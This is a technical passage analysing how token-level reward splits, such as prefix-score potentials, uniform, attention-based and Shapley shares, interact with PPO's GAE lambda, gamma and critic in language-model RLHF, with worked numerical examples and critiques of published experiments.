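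The condition covers only the spread of the weights around their mean, but the noise in a gradient estimate also depends on the mean, because each weight multiplies a random direction. A critic that has learned only the average reward-to-go removes the mean. Without a critic or any other centring, the comparison is between $\mathbb{E}[(R-\Phi)^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$, and the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(2R - \Phi)] > 0$. Both versions are approximations, since the size of the gradient term can also vary with the score.

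Splitting the variance into two parts shows how much a potential could achieve. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the true expected final score given the prefix. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R - \Phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s_t)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(V^*(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big).$$

The first part comes from tokens the model has not yet sampled, so no function of the prefix can reduce it. The second part is the error of $\Phi$ as a forecast, ignoring any constant offset. Suppose the final score has variance 4 and the first few tokens account for 0.5. A perfect potential then reduces the variance only to 3.5. Near the end of the response, where the prefix might account for 3.5, it would reduce the variance to 0.5.

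The best potential is therefore $V^*$ itself, and RUDDER's definition of an optimal redistribution leads to the same choice. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of later rewards is zero. They prove that such a redistribution must, on average, give each step a reward equal to the change in Q-value from the previous step. In text generation, the chosen token determines the next prefix, so the Q-value of a token is $V^*$ of the prefix it creates. An optimal redistribution for text is thus a prefix-based split with $\Phi = V^*$.

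With the numbers above, the redistributed rewards would be 0.2, −0.6, 1.2 and 0.4. They sum to 1.2, which is the final score of 2 minus the 0.8 expected from the prompt. RUDDER adds the 0.8 to the first reward to keep the total at 2. Without that addition, the rewards-to-go would be 1.2, 1.0, 1.6 and 0.4, the same advantages an exact critic would give, but computed without a critic.

RED's potential is the reward model's score for the prefix itself, whereas $V^*$ is the average score of the responses that the current model would write from that prefix. A prefix that stops mid-sentence may score badly even if almost every continuation turns out well. Training also changes $V^*$ but not RED's potential. How much RED helps with a weak critic depends on how closely its potential tracks $V^*$.

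Li and colleagues tested RED's tolerance for errors in the shares by adding random noise to each token's reward and subtracting the total noise at the last token. The noise had the same standard deviation as the response's own token rewards. RED still outperformed PPO with the terminal reward on their question-answering data. In the reward-to-go, this noise acts as a useless baseline. By token $t$, the trainer has added $t-1$ random amounts, and the reward-to-go is off by their sum. The noise has mean zero regardless of the text, so it adds variance but no bias. The experiment is good evidence that RED tolerates random errors in the shares, but it didn't test shares that vary systematically with what the model writes later.

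### Whole-response splits bias the gradient

PPO may ignore a past reward $c_k$ when it updates token $t$ if the prefix fixes $c_k$ before the model picks $y_t$. Under a uniform split it does not, since changing token $t$ can change the score, the length or both, and with them every share that the trainer counts as already paid. Dropping those shares leaves an error in the expected gradient at token $t$ of

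$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<t} c_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

For a prefix-based split this expression is zero, while for a whole-response split there is usually no reason for it to vanish. To see its effect, let $f_t$ be the fraction of the score paid before token $t$. The weight on token $t$, before subtracting the critic's forecast, is

$$G_t = (1 - f_t)\,R, \qquad f_t = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k<t} c_k .$$

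**Uniform shares.** Here $f_t = (t-1)/T$, so the multiplier on the score falls linearly from 1 at the first token to $1/T$ at the last. In the four-token example, the multipliers are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a 400-token response, token 201 has half the weight of the first token, and the last token has 1/400 of it.

If all responses have the same length, the expected gradient at each position still points the right way and only its size is wrong. Late tokens learn more slowly than early ones. (A $\lambda$ below one tilts the terminal reward in the opposite direction, by reducing the influence of the score on early tokens.)

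If response lengths vary, the direction can be wrong too. Suppose the model has written two tokens and the third decides between two endings. One gives a four-token response that scores 2, and the other gives an eight-token response that scores 1.5. Splitting each score evenly gives 0.5 per token for the short response and 0.1875 for the long one.

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
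| Length | 4 | 8 |
| Score, and return under both arrangements | 2 | 1.5 |
| Terminal reward: reward-to-go at token 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Uniform: reward-to-go at token 3 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Terminal reward: advantage | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Uniform: advantage | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The advantages hold if the two endings are equally likely and the critic is exact. With the terminal reward, the update raises the probability of the short, better ending, but with uniform shares it raises the probability of the long, worse one, because more of that response's score is still to come at token 3. If the model has a real choice only at token 3, repeated updates will make it converge on the response that scores 1.5 instead of the one that scores 2.

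A more accurate critic doesn't remove the length effect. Its value estimate depends only on the prefix, so subtracting it from the returns of two endings that share a prefix doesn't change the difference between them. The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the score, and negative scores favor short responses.

For ABC, $1 - f_t$ is the share of the reward model's attention on token $t$ and all later tokens. In the running example, the shares are 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and multiplying them by the score of 2 gives rewards-to-go of 2, 1.8, 1.4 and 0.2. A token's weight therefore depends on where the reward model attends in the finished text as well as on the text's score. If two endings begin at the third token and both score 2, but one receives 70% of the attention and the other 40%, their rewards-to-go are 1.4 and 0.8. The update then favors the first ending for a reason unrelated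 to quality.

The size of this effect depends on the attention pattern. Cao and colleagues observe that ABC tends to concentrate the reward near the end of the response. Where that happens, $f_t$ stays close to zero and the weights stay close to $R$ for most of the text. For most tokens, both the bias and the difference from the terminal reward are then small.

**Shapley shares.** With two pieces, the second piece's Shapley value is

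$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{2\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(R - v(\{1\})\big),$$

where $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are the scores of each piece alone. The first piece's score is already fixed when the model writes the second. SCAR therefore trains the second piece on the average of the full score and its own stand-alone score. In the running example its value is 1.75, from a stand-alone score of 1 and a full score of 2.

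A different second piece might score 3 alone but only 1 when combined with the first, perhaps because it contradicts that piece. Its Shapley value would be $1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$. The update would favor this piece over the original second piece, although the complete response would score 1 instead of 2. The first piece's share would fall from 0.25 to −1.25, but the return for the second piece excludes that share because it comes earlier in the response.

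Shapley values cause no such error when the pieces contribute independently, meaning that the full score is the sum of the stand-alone scores. The first piece's share is then its own score, which later text cannot change. The bias comes from interactions between pieces, because the Shapley formula credits the earlier piece with part of an effect that the later piece caused.

Schulman and colleagues give a condition that separates these cases. An advantage estimate gives an unbiased gradient if it equals an unbiased estimate of the token's Q-value, minus a term that depends only on states and actions sampled before that token. For the reward-to-go, the Q-value estimate can be the full score $R$, and the subtracted term is then the shares given to earlier tokens plus the critic's forecast. RED's earlier shares meet the condition, but those of the uniform, attention and Shapley splits generally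 don't. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that an estimate is biased. The numerical examples prove bias for the uniform and Shapley splits, and the attention example shows the same mechanism.

### Why policy-invariance proofs don't settle the matter

The papers on ABC, RED and SCAR all cite the same theorem to argue that their split preserves the optimal policy. It comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studies shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Poorly chosen extra rewards can change what the learner should do. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer player who is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The theorem says that the optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from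 state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. The 1999 paper also gives a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may produce worse policies without further assumptions about the environment.

RED satisfies the theorem. Its potential $\Phi$ is the prefix score for unfinished text and zero after the text ends, and adding the changes in $\Phi$ to the terminal reward gives exactly RED's token rewards. The gradient estimate is also sound, for the separate reason that $\Phi$ acts as a baseline.

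SCAR's proof cites the theorem but doesn't construct a potential. It subtracts the original rewards from the new ones and shows that the differences sum to zero over a response. The returns are therefore equal in every episode, and so is the average return of every policy. This validly proves that the objective, its optimal policies and its true gradient are unchanged. But PPO estimates that gradient from rewards-to-go rather than full returns, and equal totals don't guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. In the example with a short and a long ending, the short response has the higher return under both arrangements, but the uniform split still trains the model toward the long one.

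Chan and colleagues name a potential for ABC, but it depends on the prefix alone only under greedy decoding, and PPO samples its tokens. Even if each prefix is completed greedily, the equation in the proof holds only along the greedy path. Suppose the model departs from its greedy choice once and then continues greedily. ABC computes the token's share from the resulting text, but the potential of the prefix before that token is based on the text the model would have written without the departure. The two texts have different scores and attention weights, so the change in potential generally differs from the share that ABC assigns.

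*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews earlier work on shaping potentials that depend on more than the state. Researchers extended the original theorem to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step. A later method was presented as a way to convert any reward into this form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

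*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends only on the state lowers the Q-values of all actions in that state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If the potential also depends on the action, it lowers them by different amounts, and the learner has to add the potential back before choosing an action.

A whole-response split has a similar effect. It lowers each candidate token's expected reward-to-go by the shares assigned to earlier tokens, and these shares differ between candidates. PPO doesn't add these shares back. If it did, every token's weight would again be $R$, as it is with the terminal reward.

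RUDDER's theorem about return-equivalent problems has the same scope as SCAR's proof. Arjona-Medina and colleagues infer from it that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning". That claim is too strong for learners that use rewards-to-go when the shares depend on later events. They prefer to redistribute the return by taking differences between successive predictions of it, so each share depends only on the past. They warn that two other attribution methods use information from later in the sequence and tend to give rewards with high variance. The two-ending example shows that using later information can also cause bias.

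*S2T-RLHF* makes a more recent version of the inference, stating in a corollary that token rewards that add up to the score are a valid signal for policy gradients. The proof consists of the sum and a remark that one can compute returns and advantages from these rewards in the usual way. The paper's training procedure reweights a single advantage and doesn't rely on the corollary.

Multiplying each token's advantage by a weight avoids the decline in returns over the sequence that comes from splitting a score into token rewards. *ARCA* (2026) uses weights of this kind, and its uniform credit gives every token a weight of $1/T$. The last token therefore counts as much as the first, whereas under a uniform reward split it counts $1/T$ as much.

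Weights computed from the finished response still need separate justification. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), which trains on automatically checked answers, proves a lemma showing only that a baseline fixed before sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the "unweighted reward gradient". The method then computes token weights from the completed response, and the lemma does not extend to the weighted update.

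## Lambda and gamma below one

At $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage contains the full observed score, and the critic serves only as a baseline. Most language-model training uses a lower value. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, which covers a current training library, gives defaults of $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$. Lowering $\lambda$ replaces part of the score with the critic's later forecasts, so the way the score is split across tokens can matter more. Lowering $\gamma$ changes the objective itself. The KL coefficient stays at $\beta = 0$ here, and the mixing weight at $m = 1$.

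### How a terminal reward fades

Suppose token $t$ comes $n$ steps before the last token. Under the terminal reward, the score enters only the last TD error, and GAE gives that error a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^n$ in the advantage of token $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, writing out the sum gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The weights on the score and on the later forecasts add up to 1, so whatever the score loses, the critic gains.

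| Steps before the last token | Weight of the score, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight of later forecasts, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight of the score, $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.22 |

At 0.95 the score's weight halves every 13.5 tokens. For the first token of a 400-token response it is about one billionth.

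The score can still affect the updates for early tokens, but only through the critic. If the critic has learned that a certain opening leads to high scores, its forecast rises as soon as the model writes that opening, and the TD error there is positive. But the score's weight in the critic's own targets fades in the same way. At 150 tokens before the end, 99.95% of a target consists of the critic's earlier forecasts. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) attributes PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning to this decay and to a poor starting point for the critic.

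### Less noise in exchange for bias

The fading is worth accepting because it reduces noise. With an exact critic, the TD errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, so the variance of their weighted sum is the sum of their variances times the squared weights. If all 400 TD errors in a response have variance $v$, the first token's advantage has variance $400v$ at $\lambda = 1$ and about $10v$ at $\lambda = 0.95$. This reduction does not change the expected advantage, because the later TD errors average zero when the critic is exact.

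With an inexact critic, the later forecasts bring their errors along. Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^*(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix, where $V^*$ is the true expected score. On average, the estimate for token $t$ differs from the true advantage by the expected value of

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}) - e(s_t).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate token, so it acts as a baseline and does not bias the gradient. The errors after the token do bias it when they differ between candidates.

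Even a constant error can do this. If the critic is wrong by $c$ at every prefix, the sum equals $c(1-\lambda^n)$, which at $\lambda = 0.95$ is $0.40c$ with 10 tokens left and $0.99c$ with 100 left. A critic that underestimates therefore makes short endings look better than they are, and one that overestimates makes long endings look better than they are. The effect disappears at $\lambda = 1$.

Using a critic in GAE avoids adding bias to the policy gradient only if $\lambda = 1$ or the critic's forecasts at later prefixes are right on average. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic is safe in this respect, whatever $\lambda$ the policy uses. Their derivation correctly drops $V(s_t)$ as a baseline, but the remaining terms still contain the later forecasts.

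### What a prefix-based split changes

Because a prefix-based split has the same effect on the advantages as adding $\Phi$ to the critic, the relevant error is $V + \Phi - V^*$ instead of $V - V^*$. A bad potential can only add noise at $\lambda = 1$, but when $\lambda$ is below 1 it can also push the policy in the wrong direction.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens 150 steps before the end. One leads to a score of 1 and the other to a score of 0, and an untrained critic outputs the same number for every prefix. The table gives the expected difference between the two tokens' advantages, assuming the gap between the prefix scores after the two choices stays constant until the last token.

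| Reward | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 1 | 0.0005 |
| RED, prefix score 0.8 higher after the better token | 1 | 0.80 |
| RED, prefix score 0.5 lower after the better token | 1 | −0.50 |

With the terminal reward, the update barely distinguishes the better token from the worse one. A reward model that immediately gives the better token a higher score supplies most of the missing signal, but one that scores unfinished text wrongly reverses the signal. Training the critic reduces all of these errors, and with an exact critic the potential $\Phi$ makes no difference. The choice of $\Phi$ therefore matters most early in training, and later wherever the critic is still inaccurate.

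Many trainers initialize the critic from the reward model's weights. Before any training, such a critic outputs roughly the prefix score, so under the terminal reward it produces the same advantages as RED with a critic that outputs zero. Yuan and colleagues tried this initialization on mathematics problems with $\lambda = 0.95$. Earlier tokens tended to get more positive advantages, and the responses soon became much shorter and less accurate. They attribute this to the reward model, which learned to score only finished responses and tends to score incomplete ones low. This fits the calculation above, in which forecasts that are too low favor short endings.

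The rewards in those runs came from a program that checked answers, so the reward model's scale may not have matched theirs. Under RED the two scales would match. The result is still a reason to check whether prefix scores rise steadily with length before using them at $\lambda = 0.95$. A RED run that also starts its critic from the reward model begins with $V + \Phi = 2\Phi$, which counts the prefix scores twice until the critic adjusts.

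### Whole-response shares with a shorter reach

Under any split, the shares contribute

$$\sum_{l=0}^{n} \lambda^l c_{t+l}$$

to the advantage of token $t$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the weights on a long run of shares add up to 20, so roughly the next few dozen shares count.

For a uniform split, this sum is close to $20R/T$ for every token except the last 60 or so. The linear decline found at $\lambda = 1$ mostly disappears, but response length now has a different effect because the direct signal is proportional to the score per token. Suppose an early token determines whether the response has 200 tokens and scores 2 or has 400 tokens and scores 3. With a constant critic, the uniform split gives that token about 0.20 for the shorter response and 0.15 for the longer one, so the update favors the lower-scoring response.

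As the critic learns to forecast the remaining shares, the earlier effect gradually replaces this one. With an exact critic, the expected advantage is the same at every $\lambda$, so it has the same bias as at $\lambda = 1$. In the earlier example, where a long ending scored 1.5 and a short one 2, the update would again favor the long ending, so the length bias can change direction during a single run.

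ABC credits each token with the score multiplied by the attention on that token and those shortly after it. Credit from a phrase that receives much attention therefore reaches roughly the 20 tokens before it. If the attention is concentrated near the end of the response, the credit fades toward earlier tokens almost as quickly as it does with the terminal reward.

The size of the pieces matters for SCAR because it assigns each piece's share of the reward to the piece's last token. The first token of a 60-token sentence directly receives only about 5% of that sentence's share. It receives even less of the shares for later sentences, so credit for any benefit it brings to those sentences has to come through the critic.

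### The length experiment in the ABC paper

Chan and colleagues tested how response length affects training with the terminal reward and with the splits. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews restricted to 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 or 140–160 tokens. All methods trained stably in the short ranges. As length increased, runs with the terminal reward became less stable and often lost a good policy after reaching it. The uniform and attention splits remained stable at every length and reached higher average rewards on the longer reviews than on the short ones.

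The terminal-reward runs that didn't fail did about as well as those on shorter reviews, so the average fell mostly because a larger share of runs failed. Chan and colleagues did little tuning and say that other settings might have prevented some of the failures.

Their tables give $\gamma = 1$ but no value for $\lambda$. The code builds on TRL's trainer, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which documents a later version, lists a default of 0.95. The learning rate, clip range and initial KL coefficient in the paper all match the defaults in that version, so $\lambda$ was probably 0.95 too, although a training script could have overridden it. On that assumption, the direct weight of the score in the first token's advantage was:

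| Response length | Terminal reward | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |

Averaged over all 150 tokens of the longest responses, the direct weight is similar for the terminal reward (0.13) and the uniform split (0.12). But with the terminal reward, 92% of the total weight falls on the last 50 tokens, while the uniform split spreads it across the response.

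The uniform split was stable without any information about which tokens were good, which suggests that much of the benefit at long lengths came from placing rewards close enough to each token that GAE didn't shrink them to almost nothing. The experiment can't confirm this because it varied length but kept $\lambda$ fixed. Running the terminal reward at $\lambda = 1$ on the longest reviews would have tested the explanation directly, since every token would then have received the full score.

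### Changing lambda instead of the reward

VC-PPO, the method of Yuan and colleagues, runs GAE twice on the same rewards, with $\lambda = 0.95$ to compute the policy's advantages and $\lambda = 1$ to compute the critic's targets. With $\lambda = 1$, each prefix's target is the observed reward-to-go and doesn't include the critic's own predictions. The critic can then learn about the score at every distance from the end, while the policy keeps its low-noise advantage estimates.

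They tested it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, paid at the end. After pretraining the critic and fixing its $\lambda$ at 1, they varied the policy's $\lambda$:

| Policy $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

In the same setting, ordinary PPO reached 5.6% and GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8%. Responses could be thousands of tokens long, so even at $\lambda = 0.99$ the score had almost no direct weight on the early tokens. Those tokens got nearly all of their signal through the critic's value estimates, which worked better than the direct but noisy estimate at $\lambda = 1$.

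The evidence for separate lambdas is somewhat ambiguous. The paper reports 29.4% for VC-PPO "w/o Decoupled-GAE", and that row matches the $\lambda = 1$ row above on AIME and on a set of science questions, so the comparison run probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it measures the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but not the harm from training the critic at $\lambda = 0.95$.

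Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, provide better evidence on that point. Their method combines seven changes to PPO, including separate lambdas, and scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without separate lambdas it scored 33, which they attribute to the reward decaying as it propagates back through the response. Removing critic pretraining instead lowered the score to 11. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, but the paper reports no repeat runs for the reduced versions.

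VAPO also sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives a lambda of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The reach of GAE, measured by the sum of its weights, is then always about 5% of the response length. Without this change, VAPO scored 45.

Under this rule, the weight of the score at the first token is roughly $\lambda^l$, which stays near $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, however long the response is, so almost none of the score reaches the beginning directly. As responses get longer, $\lambda$ approaches 1, but the number of steps grows at the same rate, so the score's weight at a fixed fraction of the way through the response hardly changes. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) concludes instead that the advantages for very long responses approach the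 Monte Carlo form, the observed reward-to-go minus the forecast. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a $\lambda$ below 0.95 and makes the score fade faster than usual. Below 20 tokens it gives a negative $\lambda$, so an implementation for short chat replies would need a lower limit on $\lambda$.

These results show that a long response with a terminal reward doesn't by itself require a split. Separate lambdas remove the fading from the critic's targets, and if the critic predicts the score accurately, a prefix-based split adds nothing to the advantages. However, the critics in both papers were large and had been trained before the policy started to change. In a small run like the GPT-2 experiment, the critic may never become good enough, and a well-chosen potential can supply information it lacks.

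Separate lambdas also weaken the case for a uniform split, which helps mainly by placing some reward near every token and still has its length bias. Neither VC-PPO nor VAPO was compared with a split. A useful experiment would compare the terminal reward, uniform shares and RED, each with the critic's $\lambda$ at 0.95 and at 1. NVIDIA's library supports separate and length-dependent lambdas but turns them off by default, so under standard settings the reward signal still fades with distance, which a split can offset.

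### Gamma below one

Lowering $\lambda$ changes only how PPO estimates the advantage, whereas a lower $\gamma$ changes the return being optimised. Splitting the score across tokens moves part of it earlier, where it is discounted less.

In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$, the prompt-only score is 0, and there are two possible two-token responses. Response A has a prefix score of 0.10 after its first token and a final score of 1.00. Response B has a prefix score of 0.90 and a final score of 0.95.

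| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward: token rewards | 0, 1.00 | 0, 0.95 |
| Terminal reward: discounted return | 0.900 | 0.855 |
| Plain differences: token rewards | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.05 |
| Plain differences: discounted return | 0.910 | 0.945 |
| Discounted differences: token rewards | 0.09, 0.90 | 0.81, 0.05 |
| Discounted differences: discounted return | 0.900 | 0.855 |

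Response A is better, but when the token rewards are plain differences of prefix scores, B has the higher discounted return because it collects most of its score at the first token. No critic can correct this, since even an exact critic would predict the wrong return.

The last two rows use the form from the shaping theorem. Each token except the last receives $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the last receives $R - \Phi(s_T)$, so the intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted return. The token rewards no longer add up to the score (0.99 for A and 0.86 for B), so the bookkeeping check has to use discounted sums. Each TD error before the last is $\gamma U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$, where $U = V + \Phi$, so the redistribution is still equivalent to changing the critic.

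For longer responses, the discounted return under plain differences is

$$\gamma^{T-1}R - \Phi(s_1) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The final sum is a bonus for high prefix scores. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting in robotics, the final score of a 400-token response has a weight of 0.018 and the intermediate prefix scores have a combined weight of 0.98. PPO would train the model almost entirely to write openings that the reward model scores highly.

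For the uniform, attention and Shapley splits, multiplying each share by $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives it the same discounted value as if the trainer had assigned it to the last token, which restores the original return. This scaling doesn't remove the gradient bias caused by shares depending on later text.

Even a correct split preserves only the discounted objective, which already favors some response lengths over others. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score of 1 is discounted to 0.37 at the end of a 100-token response and to 0.018 at the end of a 400-token one. Setting $\gamma = 1$, as the ABC experiments and both libraries' defaults do, avoids the whole problem.

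### A discount that follows attention

Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, replace $\gamma$ with a gate $\kappa_t$ that varies from token to token. Their method, CompPO, measures how concentrated the language model's last-layer attention is when it writes a token. If a few earlier tokens receive most of the attention, the gate is high, and if the attention is spread out, the gate is low. The gate always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and it enters both the TD error and the GAE recursion:

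$$\delta_t = r_t + \kappa_t V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\kappa_t \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

CompPO also replaces the usual critic with a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and uses the same gate. The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with the reward at the end and five runs per version. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems was:

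| | Standard critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate of 0.61 | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Attention gate | 55.2% | 61.4% |

GRPO reached 53.8%. Shuffling the gates among tokens lowered the full method's accuracy to 58.7%, so matching the gates to their tokens helped. In a separate test across several learning rates and KL coefficients, 10 of 12 CompPO runs were stable, compared with 3 of 12 for ordinary PPO.

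These gains are hard to attribute to better credit for distant tokens. The average gate was 0.61, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ the weight on later TD errors falls by about 42% per token, compared with 5% in ordinary GAE. The critic can't compensate, because the gate also discounts its predictions. The gate can't exceed 0.9, so even with an exact critic, less than 0.003% of the score would reach a token 100 tokens before the end, and responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long. The fixed gate of 0.61 has the same problem. The four-way comparison has no version with an undiscounted return. It shows that the attention gate beats a constant discount of the same average size, which is a much weaker baseline than VC-PPO.

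Shi and colleagues did not test token-level rewards. Combining the gate with a prefix-based split would require each token's share to be $\kappa_t\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. With plain differences, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, the heavy discount would make early prefix scores count far more than the final score.

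## What the critic has to learn

The critic trains on rewards-to-go, which splitting the reward across tokens changes. With an exact critic, a prefix-based split does not change the advantages. But real critics start out inaccurate, so the effect of a split depends on the critic's initial outputs and how quickly it can learn its new target. As before, $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $m = 1$.

### The target under each split

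With the terminal reward, an exact critic outputs $V^*(s_t)$, the expected final score. With a prefix-based split, it outputs $V^*(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$, the expected further rise in the prefix score by the end of the response. With a whole-response split, it outputs the expected sum of the remaining shares, $\mathbb{E}[(1-f_t)R \mid s_t]$, where $R$ is the final score and $f_t$ is the fraction of it already given out. For uniform shares and a fixed length $T$, this target falls linearly to $R/T$ at the last token.

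Under a prefix-based split at $\lambda = 1$, the part of the target's variance that the critic can learn is $\operatorname{Var}(V^* - \Phi)$, compared with $\operatorname{Var}(V^*)$ under the terminal reward. The split reduces this variance under the same condition that makes $\Phi$ a noise-reducing baseline, but a noisy potential increases it. If the potential is perfect, no critic can predict the target better than a constant does.

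The shape of the target matters as well as its size. Suppose the reward model lowers its score by 0.5 whenever the text breaks off inside a sentence. The terminal-reward target stays flat within the sentence because nearly every continuation finishes it. RED's target rises by 0.5 inside each sentence and drops again at the full stop, so the critic has to learn the reward model's penalty with the opposite sign. Until it does, the jumps remain in $V + \Phi$. A critic that starts from the language model has to learn the internal features for this, which a critic that shares the reward model's weights already has.

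A uniform split gives the critic smaller values to predict, but those values depend on how long the response will be. Suppose every response scores 2 and is either 200 or 400 tokens long, with equal probability. Before token 101, the remaining shares add up to 1 in the short case and 1.5 in the long one. If the length can't be predicted from the prefix, the best forecast is 1.25, which is always wrong by 0.25. Under the terminal reward, a forecast of 2 would always be right. With ABC, the critic has to predict how the reward model's attention will be distributed over text that the policy hasn't written yet.

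### The value loss in the ABC paper

Chan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single-turn dialogue and found that the value loss, the critic's squared error on its training targets, was much lower with ABC than with the terminal reward. They infer that the critic converged faster and became more accurate, which would make the policy gradient estimates better and less biased. They suggest this may be why an automatic judge preferred ABC's responses 69% of the time.

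A lower value loss doesn't mean that a critic is more accurate, because the two critics have different targets. For example, multiplying every reward by 0.1 would cut the loss a hundredfold without improving the critic.

PPO's way of building targets makes the problem worse. The target is the advantage estimate plus the old forecast, $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, so before the first gradient step the squared error at a token is exactly $\hat{A}_t^2$. Any arrangement that produces smaller advantages therefore starts with a lower value loss, whether or not those advantages are right. The table gives the mean squared error for a 150-token response with a score of 6, roughly the average in the dialogue runs, when the critic outputs zero everywhere:

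| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 36 | 2.5 |
| Uniform split | 12.1 | 0.5 |

Neither critic has learned anything, yet the uniform split's loss is three times lower in one column and almost five times lower in the other.

Training doesn't close the gap, because even an exact critic makes errors. With a fixed response length and $\lambda = 1$, its error under a uniform split is $(1-f_t)^2$ times its error under the terminal reward. Averaged over the response, the error is a third as large if the score stays equally uncertain until the last token, and half as large if the uncertainty falls linearly. ABC's figures would differ because it divides the score by attention instead of position, but the error still shrinks wherever ABC assigns part of the score before the last token. ABC's critic may also have been better, and the loss curve can't separate that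 effect from the shrinkage.

Explained variance, the fraction of the targets' variance that the critic predicts, corrects for scale but can still misrepresent how good the critic is. Under a uniform split, a critic that tracks only position can explain much of the variance, because the targets fall towards zero along the response. With a perfect potential, nothing predictable remains in the target, so an exact critic explains none of the variance at a given position, even though its advantages are as good as any critic's can be.

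Comparing each arrangement's GAE estimates with advantages that don't come from a critic would settle the question. To get these reference values, one would freeze the policy, sample some tokens, and generate many continuations from the prefix before each token and from the prefix that includes it. The difference between the two average final scores estimates the token's true advantage. The comparison could use correlation as well as squared error, so that scale alone doesn't determine the result.

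Estimating the reference values takes many samples. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2, then 64 continuations on each side give a standard error of about 0.35, which is probably larger than most single-token advantages. But this noise is independent of the critics' errors and adds the same expected amount to every arrangement's squared error, so the ranking would still be informative over a few thousand tokens. Because the reference uses the original score, it would also reveal the bias of whole-response splits, which can't be detected by measuring fit to the split's own targets.

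For RED, a test that compares the two critics' mean squared errors on fresh responses takes less compute. At $\lambda = 1$, the RED critic's error is $R - \Phi - V$ and the terminal-reward critic's error is $R - V$. Both are errors in forecasting the final score, so their mean squares are directly comparable. The test's targets must use $\lambda = 1$ even if training doesn't. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a critic whose forecast of the final score stays constant throughout a response has zero TD error at every token except the last, so its loss is low even though it is useless.

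### Starting the critic from the reward model

Yuan and colleagues call it common practice to copy the reward model's weights into the critic, but not everyone does it. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), Yin, Yang and colleagues train a reward model that scores short segments of text and start the critic from the same language model as the policy. Such a critic needs a new output layer, whose first predictions have no learned relation to the score.

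A copied critic starts at $V = \Phi$, so under the terminal reward its TD errors are RED's shares. In the running example, the prefix scores before the four tokens are 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the final score is 2:

| First-batch TD errors | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward, critic at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
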